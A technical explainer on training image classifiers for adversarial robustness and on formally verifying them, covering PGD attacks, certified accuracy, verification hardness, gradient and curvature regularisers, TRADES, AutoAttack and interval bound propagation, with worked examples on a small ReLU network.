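# Training neural networks for robustness with regularisation and formal verification

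## What is a robust network, and what counts as proof?

Neural networks that classify images can change their answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Robust training methods try to prevent this, usually by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises. Formal verification is an older branch of computer science that aims to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. Neural networks are programs too, and over the past decade researchers have built verifiers for them, then training methods that produce networks those verifiers can check.

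Nobody can write a full specification for most of what neural networks do. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of cat recognition, where no mathematical definition exists of recognising a cat correctly. Robustness can be specified without such a definition, because it requires only that the right answer for a given photograph stay right for every photograph very close to it, and "very close" can be defined mathematically.

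### Networks, losses and adversarial examples

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is called active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the output of a ReLU network is a linear function of its input, so the function the network computes is made of linear pieces that meet where neurons switch. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

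Training sets the network's weights, θ. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the network's scores for input x are when the correct class is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, falls towards zero as the correct class's score rises above the others. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many small batches of examples. A regulariser is a term R added to the loss to penalise an unwanted trait of the network, here sensitivity to the input. Training then minimises L + λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

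An ordinary loss measures error only at the training examples, so it doesn't reward good behaviour at nearby points. An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong even though it is very close to an ordinary one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that correctly classified 99.2% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they shifted every pixel by 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raised the loss, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

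### The perturbation ball and the worst case

Defining a small change requires a measure of distance. The perturbation ball around an input x₀ is the set of inputs within distance ε of it, and its shape depends on the norm used. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so in an ℓ2 ball, the more one pixel changes, the less the others can. In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ2 ball is a disc.

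The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the answer is right while the margin is positive. A network is robust at x₀ if the margin stays positive everywhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues turned this into a training objective of the following form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

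The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change δ can cause at one example. The outer minimisation finds the weights that give the lowest average of this worst-case loss over the data. If the inner maximum could be computed exactly, the rest would be ordinary training. Nearly all the difficulty in this field arises because the inner maximum usually can't be computed exactly for networks of useful size.

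For a very small network it can. Take the two-input network

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

whose output is the margin itself. At x₀ = (1, 0.5) the first term is 1.5 and the second 0.5, so the margin is 1.

An ℓ∞ change of up to 0.3 lets the first input range over [0.7, 1.3] and the second over [0.2, 0.8]. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.9, so the first neuron is active throughout the ball. The difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 1.1, so the second neuron can be active or inactive; such a neuron is called unstable. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, both neurons pass their input on and the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. Where x₁ < x₂, the second neuron outputs zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 1.4. The true worst margin is therefore 0.4, which occurs at (1, 0.2).

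The same two cases give the largest ball in which the answer is safe. For any radius below 0.5, x₂ stays above 0 and x₁ above 0.5, so both 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are positive. At radius 0.5 the ball includes the point (1, 0), where the margin is 1 − 1 = 0, so the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.5. The ℓ2 radius is also 0.5 here, because (1, 0) is at Euclidean distance 0.5 and the disc fits inside the square.

With two classes, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^(−m)), so the ordinary loss at this example is about 0.31 and the worst-case loss at radius 0.3 is about 0.51. Training with the min-max objective is meant to reduce the worst-case loss.

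### Attacks bound the worst case from below

The standard way to search the ball for a bad point is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for an ℓ∞ ball.

1. Start at x₀ or at a random point of the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each coordinate whether raising it would raise the loss.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
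4. If the new point lies outside the ball, clip each coordinate back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, perhaps restarting from other points.

In symbols, with Π for the clipping,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack behind the fall to 6.4%, takes a single step of length ε from x₀. On the two-input network, the margin's gradient at x₀ is (0, 2), so PGD lowers x₂, leaves x₁ unchanged, and stops at (1, 0.2) with a margin of 0.4. The case analysis proved that this is the true minimum; the PGD run alone was not enough to establish it. In general, an attack returns the loss at one point it found, which is a lower bound on the maximum loss over the ball.

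Adversarial training perturbs each batch of inputs with an attack such as PGD, then updates the weights by gradient descent on the perturbed inputs. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions, since the gradient at a maximiser of the inner problem then gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so the theorem does not strictly apply, though Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in practice. The strength of the attack also matters. When they trained with FGSM at a large ε, the network overfitted to that narrow set of perturbed inputs and showed no robustness to PGD.

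Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained with PGD, got 98.8% of unperturbed images right. Under attacks with ε = 0.3, the same network's accuracy fell as the attacker made more effort, from 95.6% against FGSM to 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% against 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. They also ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better, but conceded that isolated, much worse points might exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, later searched the balls with an exact solver and found adversarial examples that a strong gradient attack had missed. They also noted that several defences that looked successful when published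 had failed against attacks designed for them.

### Relaxations bound it from above

A relaxation takes the opposite approach and bounds the network's outputs over the whole ball instead of testing individual points. It encloses the set of outputs that the network can produce on the ball in a larger, simpler set, then finds the worst margin in that larger set. One way to build the enclosure is to pass a lower and an upper bound through each neuron in turn, and another is to bound the output by linear functions of the input. Because the enclosure may contain outputs that no real input produces, this margin can be lower than the true worst margin but never higher. For the two-input network at radius 0.3, any valid relaxation must return 0.4 or less. A positive result proves that the network is robust at that input, but a negative result can mean either that the network is not robust or that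 the enclosure is too loose, and the margin alone is not enough to determine which.

This gives three accuracies, all measured on the same test set and at the same ε:

- Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that the answer holds in the whole ball.
- True robust accuracy is the share for which the answer does in fact hold in the whole ball.
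- Empirical robust accuracy is the share that stay correct under the attacks someone tried.

Every input with a valid proof is truly robust, and every truly robust input survives every attack, since there is nothing for the attack to find. Each group of inputs contains the one before it, and so

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed inputs that the network classifies correctly, is at least as high as all three. Certified and empirical figures are two bounds on the same unknown quantity, though papers often print them side by side as if they were competing scores.

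The bounds sometimes meet, as they did when Tjeng and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier at ℓ∞ radius 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others. The classifier's true robust accuracy is therefore 95.62%, and no future attack within that radius can lower it. More often a gap remains, and its size depends on how the network was trained. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports relaxation bounds that are very loose for ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, and much closer to the true values for networks trained with such a bound in the loss. An adversarially trained network may well be robust at most inputs even when a verifier that uses little compute can prove this for very few of them.

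### Soundness, completeness and the cost of certainty

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Without soundness, the left half of the inequality fails and a "certified" result guarantees nothing. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it also settles every case with either a proof or a genuine counterexample. Relaxations on their own are sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers analyse the network exactly, typically by splitting on the state of unstable neurons, as in the two-case argument above. Tjeng and colleagues note that complete verifiers also leave cases open when they have a time limit. Li, Xie and Li (2020) observe in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that an attack that always finds an adversarial example when one exists would be a complete verifier.

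Complete verification isn't used everywhere because the problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed justification for "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced one of the first verifiers for ReLU networks of practical interest, claimed to prove that the verification problem is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

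The easier half shows that the problem is in NP. If an ℓ∞ ball contains an input with a margin of zero or less, a nondeterministic algorithm can guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive at that input. With those states fixed, the network is linear, and finding the input becomes a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time.

The harder half of the proof encodes 3SAT, a known NP-complete problem, as a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables. For each variable, two ReLUs compute |xᵢ − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. For each clause, another ReLU computes max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of xᵢ for every plain variable in the clause and 1 − xᵢ for every negated one. When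 every input is 0 or 1, this term is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The output y is the sum of the variable terms minus the sum of the clause terms. It cannot exceed n/2, and it equals n/2 only at an assignment that satisfies the formula.

The construction can be stated as a robustness problem. The allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½. If we define the margin as n/2 − y, it is positive throughout the ball exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast complete verifier could also solve 3SAT quickly. The construction needs only one hidden layer of neurons.

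Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving that a property holds for every input is the complement of that problem and is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) points out. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the property, but a proof has to cover every input.

The obvious complete method tries both states of every neuron, which can mean solving 2ⁿ linear problems for n ReLUs. A better method enumerates only the linear pieces that actually occur, but their number can still grow as the layer width raised to a power that increases with both the number of inputs and the depth. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this enumeration is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming a standard conjecture about how long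 3SAT must take. Li and colleagues cite a limit on approximation as well: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

These hardness results concern the hardest networks someone could construct. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that the hardness survives small random changes to every weight, so it does not depend on finely tuned weights. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and some are not. Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, largely because most of those neurons were stable within the ball. The training method determines which network has to be verified, so choosing a suitable method may make it possible to avoid the hard ones.

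### Terms that discourage and terms that prove

The training terms in this field fall into two families, according to what a low value of the term guarantees.

Terms in the first family discourage sensitivity. A designer may penalise a large gradient of the loss with respect to the input, or a large difference between the outputs at x₀ and at a perturbed copy. Adversarial training also belongs here, though it replaces the data instead of adding a term. Each of these methods evaluates the network at x₀ or at a few chosen points near it. A low value is evidence, often good evidence, that the network is stable near x₀, but the network may still give a wrong answer at a point in the ball that was not checked.

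Terms in the second family carry a proof. A relaxation first computes a lower bound on the margin against each other class, valid for the whole ball. The verified loss is the ordinary loss evaluated at those lower bounds, and it satisfies

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\le\; L_{\text{ver}}(\theta,x,y),$$

as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write it in slightly different notation. With cross-entropy, a verified loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 forces every one of those lower bounds above zero, so at that example the value of the loss is itself a certificate. An adversarial loss of 0.51, like the one PGD finds on the two-input network, is also below 0.69 and certifies nothing, because it describes a single point.

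The certificate holds only for the weights and training input that produced it. Measuring certified accuracy still requires running a verifier on each test input after training. Training on the bound makes that verification more likely to succeed. As Albarghouthi explains, a relaxation can fail to prove that a perfectly robust network is robust, and including the relaxation in the loss steers gradient descent towards networks whose robustness it can prove.

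## What do penalties on gradients and output changes achieve?

Penalties that discourage sensitivity without proving anything mostly start from a first-order approximation. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at input x, with the weights and the label held fixed, and ∇ℓ(x) for its input gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises with each coordinate of the input. For a small change δ,

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x).$$

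In an ℓ∞ ball, an attacker raises the right-hand side most by moving every coordinate by ε, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative. This adds ε times the sum of the absolute entries, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. In an ℓ2 ball the best move is along the gradient itself, and it adds ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. Every norm on changes has such a partner for gradients, its dual norm ‖·‖₊, so in general

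$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_{+}.$$

The input-gradient penalty turns this estimate into a training loss, ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₊, sometimes with the norm squared. The weight λ takes the place of the radius. A larger λ protects against larger input changes, if the approximation still holds for changes of that size, but usually reduces clean accuracy more.

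### Where the first-order estimate fails

The approximation can overestimate the robust radius, as it does for the two-input network at (0.9, 1.0). There the sum x₁ + x₂ is 1.9 and the difference x₁ − x₂ is −0.1, so the second neuron is inactive, the margin is 1.9 and the margin's gradient is (1, 1). If the margin kept falling at that rate, an attacker would need an ℓ2 change of 1.9/√2 ≈ 1.34 to bring it to zero. A smaller change is enough if the attacker lowers only x₂. After the first 0.1, the second neuron becomes active and the margin becomes 2x₂, which falls twice as fast and reaches zero at (0.9, 0). The true ℓ2 radius is 1.0, so the estimate is about a third too large.

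An attack that follows the gradient can fail in the same way. In an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.2 around the same point, an ℓ2 version of PGD that starts at the centre lowers both coordinates equally, so x₁ − x₂ stays at −0.1 and the second neuron never becomes active. The attack stops near (0.05, 0.15) with a margin of about 0.2, but the ball also contains (0.9, −0.2), where the margin is −0.4.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out what a guarantee would need in addition to a small gradient. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear prediction, over all inputs and all changes of size up to ε, and let ℓ₀ be a loss value below which the answer is always right. Then the answer is safe in the whole ball if

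$$\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_{+}+\omega(\varepsilon)<\ell_0 .$$

This would be a proof if we could compute ω(ε), but that is feasible only for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling, so their bound can fail. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 (8 steps on the usual 0–255 colour scale), the estimated bound put the error rate at no more than 55.3%, but attacks raised it to 58.7%.

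The penalty also adds computation, because training has to differentiate a quantity that is already a derivative. The standard method, double backpropagation, is slow on large networks. Finlay and Oberman instead moved a short distance h along the gradient direction d and penalised ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)², which needs only two ordinary backward passes. Their CIFAR-10 network took 5.2 hours to train, compared with 2.1 for ordinary training and 12.1 for adversarial training with a seven-step attack. Under the best of four attacks on 1,000 images, it kept 81.5% accuracy at a radius of 2/255, close to the 83.2% of an adversarially trained network. At 8/255 it kept 41.3%, compared with 54.0% for a network adversarially trained at that radius. One would expect this wider gap from an approximation that gets worse with distance.

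### Penalising the scores instead of the loss

The loss gradient also depends on how confident the network is. With two classes and cross-entropy, the gradient equals −∇m/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. Multiplying the example network's output by 10 leaves every answer and the true radius of 1.0 unchanged, but it raises the margin at (0.9, 1.0) to 19 and reduces the length of the loss gradient from 0.18 to less than one ten-millionth. Training can therefore lower the penalty by scaling up the scores, without making the network more robust.

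A Jacobian penalty closes this loophole by acting on the scores themselves. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of derivatives of every class score fᵢ with respect to every input coordinate xⱼ, and a common form of the loss is

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2 .$$

Multiplying the scores by 10 now makes the penalty 100 times larger. The weight λ controls how flat the scores must be, and setting it too high shrinks the margin along with the slopes. Finlay and Oberman point out that shrinking both together does not improve robustness. Computing the exact Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, which means ten for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The Jacobian still describes the slopes at only a single point. In the two-input network, the margin's gradient has length 1.41 at (0.9, 1.0) and length 2 just over 0.1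 away. A different method limits the weights to bound the slope everywhere, which does give a guarantee.

### Penalising the bend

If the slope of the loss changes near an input, a designer can penalise that change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, came to this idea by studying adversarial training. They found that a few epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training made the loss around each image much closer to linear, and asked whether this explained the network's robustness.

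Their analysis assumes that the loss near x is quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss that would change the answer, g the input gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the sharpest upward bend. A change of length α can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α + ½να², so the smallest change r* that alters the answer satisfies

$$\|r^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

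As the curvature ν approaches zero, the bound approaches the first-order estimate c/‖g‖. If c and ‖g‖ are both 1, the bound is 1 with no curvature and 0.5 with ν = 4.

Their regulariser, CURE, compares the gradient at x with the gradient a short step away:

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla\ell(x)}{\|\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla\ell(x)\|_2}.$$

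Here λ sets the strength of the flattening and h the distance over which it applies. The distance has to be finite, because a ReLU network's scores have zero curvature everywhere except at the kinks between their linear pieces. The penalty adds two backward passes to each training step, whereas a strong attack needs about ten. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. A ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, kept 36.3% accuracy, against 43.7% after adversarial training and 0.0% after ordinary training. For a WideResNet-28-10, with 28 layers of ten times the usual width, the figures were 41.4%, 45.8% and 0.0%. Flattening the loss therefore recovers most, but not all, of what adversarial training achieves. One likely reason for the gap is that CURE penalises curvature in only one direction. The penalty would be zero if applied to the margin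 of the two-input network at (0.9, 1.0), because a step along the gradient never activates the second neuron.

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches for the bend instead of guessing where it is. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the worst departure from linearity in the ball as

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

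and train on

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,\big|\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|,$$

where δ_LLR is the change that attains the maximum. The weight λ controls how straight the loss must be and μ how steep it may be in that direction. For any δ in the ball, the loss changes by at most |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x), so an exact γ would give a valid bound on the worst case. In practice a few steps of gradient search supply γ, and such a search can miss the maximum just as PGD can.

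LLR trains faster than adversarial training because its search needs few steps. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 with two search steps in 7 hours on 128 TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training with 30 attack steps. Under a strong attack on 1,000 images, the LLR network classified 47.0% correctly and the adversarially trained one 39.7%. At 16/255, accuracy fell below 8% for every method they tested. They observed that the attack at this size added visible parts of other objects to the image.

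### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

TRADES penalises a change in the output itself. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, begin by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that an allowed change can make wrong, into two parts. One is the ordinary error. The other is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the network gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. The loss has a term for each:

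$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of class probabilities is from another. The second term doesn't use the label, so training can also use unlabelled images. PGD approximates the maximum, starting from a slightly perturbed copy of x because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x itself. With ten PGD steps, a TRADES update takes about as much computation as an adversarial training update, which Zhang and colleagues put at more than ten times that of an ordinary update.

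The weight β controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes with inputs on a line whose correct label flips every ε. A perfect classifier labels every original input correctly, but a small change to any input can make it wrong. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no change to the input alters its answer. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 at radius 0.031 (about 8/255), raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger WideResNet-34-10 and β = 6, TRADES had 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training.

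### Gradient masking and the attacks that exposed it

Many early defences did well in tests because the attacks were bad at finding errors. This failure is known as gradient masking, where a network's gradients no longer lead an attack to nearby adversarial examples. It happens when inflated output scores make the loss gradient vanishingly small, or when the loss surface is so jagged that the gradient at one point is useless a short step away.

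Zhang and colleagues list five CIFAR-10 defences of this kind that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2018 with methods built to get around the masking. Four of them kept between 0% and 9% accuracy at radius 0.031, and the fifth kept 15% at half that radius. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with two older regularisers and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy fell to 0.15% with a penalty on the difference between outputs at x and at a randomly perturbed copy, and to 0% with an input-gradient penalty. The network with the gradient penalty had a clean accuracy of 95.3%, the same as an ordinary one, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to change much. The random-noise result is easier to interpret, because stability in random directions is weak evidence of stability in the worst direction.

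Adversarial training can mask gradients too. When Qin and colleagues trained with only one or two PGD steps, the loss surface became extremely non-linear, and accuracy under their strongest attack was 0.0%. Four steps gave 45.9%, while LLR with two steps gave 44.5% under the same attack. Mądry and colleagues saw the single-step version of this failure, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting, when they trained with FGSM. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) reports that added noise prevents catastrophic overfitting at small radii, but that larger radii need an explicit regulariser, often one for local linearity. It also finds that a loss mixing attacks with computed bounds can prevent the problem.

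Weak attacks can also rank methods incorrectly. Qin and colleagues used four methods to train the same WideResNet-40-8 with a smooth activation function, then tested each network on CIFAR-10 with a weak and a strong attack at 8/255. The weak attack takes 20 signed gradient steps. The strong one targets every wrong class separately and starts from 20 random points.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strong attack |
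|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 56.4% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training ranks first under the weak attack and third under the strong one. The lead TRADES had over adversarial training in the original paper shrinks to less than one point.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, made such comparisons more uniform by fixing the attack. It combines four methods, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third looks for the nearest input that the network classifies differently. The fourth, Square Attack, changes patches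 of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. As of September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for empirical robustness.

No fixed set of attacks can adequately test every defence. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist for evaluations therefore also includes adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against one defence with full knowledge of how it works, and checks that each attack has converged. If a gradient-free attack lowers accuracy more than PGD does, gradient masking is the likely cause. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on CURE and found no sign of masking, since accuracy was 44.5% under the gradient-free attack and 41.4% under PGD.

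Networks trained with TRADES can be less robust than their accuracy under PGD suggests. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, changing only the random seed. A normal run had 24.4% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while an unstable run had 28.7% and 10.4%. Choosing between them by PGD accuracy would therefore have selected the worse network. With batches of 256 images, 7 runs in 10 were unstable at β = 3, but none were at β = 6. Li and colleagues suspect the loss term that compares the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images, because training can reduce this term by making the attack fail. In some epochs, the unstable network classified perturbed training images more accurately than clean ones.

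### Gradient penalties on ImageNet

For years the input-gradient penalty seemed a weak substitute for adversarial training, especially on large images. Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, had the right class among its top five answers for 47% of images under attacks of size 2/255 and for 4% at 8/255. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested the penalty on a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network that uses a smooth activation function. They minimised 0.8 times the cross-entropy plus 1.2 times a scaled ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, computed on unperturbed images only.

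Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255, the network trained with the penalty kept 51.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for one trained adversarially with three PGD steps. Their clean accuracies were 77.8% and 77.2%, respectively. Each batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 with adversarial training and 0.75 with ordinary training. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy by 0.9 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

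The activation function explains much of the earlier failure. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the same penalty, once with ReLU and once with GELU, a similar but smooth function. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.8% with ReLU and 30.0% with GELU. With adversarial training, the difference was small (31.6% and 32.6%). Gradient descent cannot reliably reduce a penalty on a ReLU network's gradient, because that gradient jumps at every kink. In a smooth network the gradient changes gradually, so a small gradient at x is also better evidence that the gradient is small at nearby points.

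### Current records, and what produced them

RobustBench had 98 CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 when *VanillaBench* (2026) drew on it, and the newest was from 2024. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the leading entry in mid-2026 was a WideResNet-94-16 trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, who reported about 74% accuracy for it under AutoAttack in 2024.

Little of that progress seems to come from the choice of regulariser. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small PreActResNet-18 with ordinary ten-step adversarial training reaches 46.9% under AutoAttack at the same radius, about 27 points below the record. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, which kept the network and data fixed, LLR and adversarial training differed by only three points. Most of the remaining gap probably comes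 from larger networks and more training images, including synthetic ones, though these figures don't show how much each contributes.

In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' 2024 comparison on ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy at 4/255 is 59.6%, for a large Swin Transformer with adversarial training. The base-size version reached 56.2% with the same recipe, and an older adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 35.0%. The architecture and its training recipe together therefore account for about 21 points, and the larger size for another 3.4. Replacing adversarial training with the gradient penalty lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 points.

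## How does a proof become part of the training loss?

Certified training minimises the verified loss instead of the loss at inputs that an attack has found. For each wrong class j, a relaxation supplies a number m̲ⱼ, a lower bound on the correct class's lead over class j. With cross-entropy, the verified loss is

$$L_{\text{ver}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{-\underline m_j}\Big).$$

The relaxations that need the least computation calculate these numbers from the weights with additions, multiplications and maxima. Backpropagation can therefore compute how L_ver changes with each weight, as it does for an ordinary loss. Gradient descent then lowers L_ver, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. When this bound falls, the guarantee for that example becomes stronger.

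### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to get the bounds. It stores a lower and an upper bound for every neuron and passes them through the network layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b changes them to

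$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are needed because each input can move in whichever direction its weight makes worse. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes.

For the two-input network at x₀ = (1, 0.5) and ℓ∞ radius 0.3, the steps are:

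1. The inputs have centres 1 and 0.5, both with radius 0.3.
2. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Their centres are 1.5 and 0.5, and both radii are 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the intervals are [0.9, 2.1] and [−0.1, 1.1].
3. ReLU leaves the first interval unchanged and turns the second into [0, 1.1].
4. The margin is the first neuron minus the second, so its lower bound is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2.

The true worst margin is 0.4, so the network is robust here, but IBP does not prove it. The verified loss is 0.80, compared with a true worst-case loss of 0.51.

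The error arises because IBP treats the two neurons as independent, although they share their inputs. The first neuron reaches 0.9 only at (0.7, 0.2) and the second reaches 1.1 only at (1.3, 0.2), so no single input produces both values. At a general radius ε, IBP's lower bound is (1.5 − 2ε) − (0.5 + 2ε) = 1 − 4ε, while the true worst margin is 1 − 2ε. IBP can therefore prove robustness only below radius 0.25, half the true radius of 0.5. Below 0.25, both neurons are active throughout the ball and the network is linear there, so ReLU doesn't contribute to the error.

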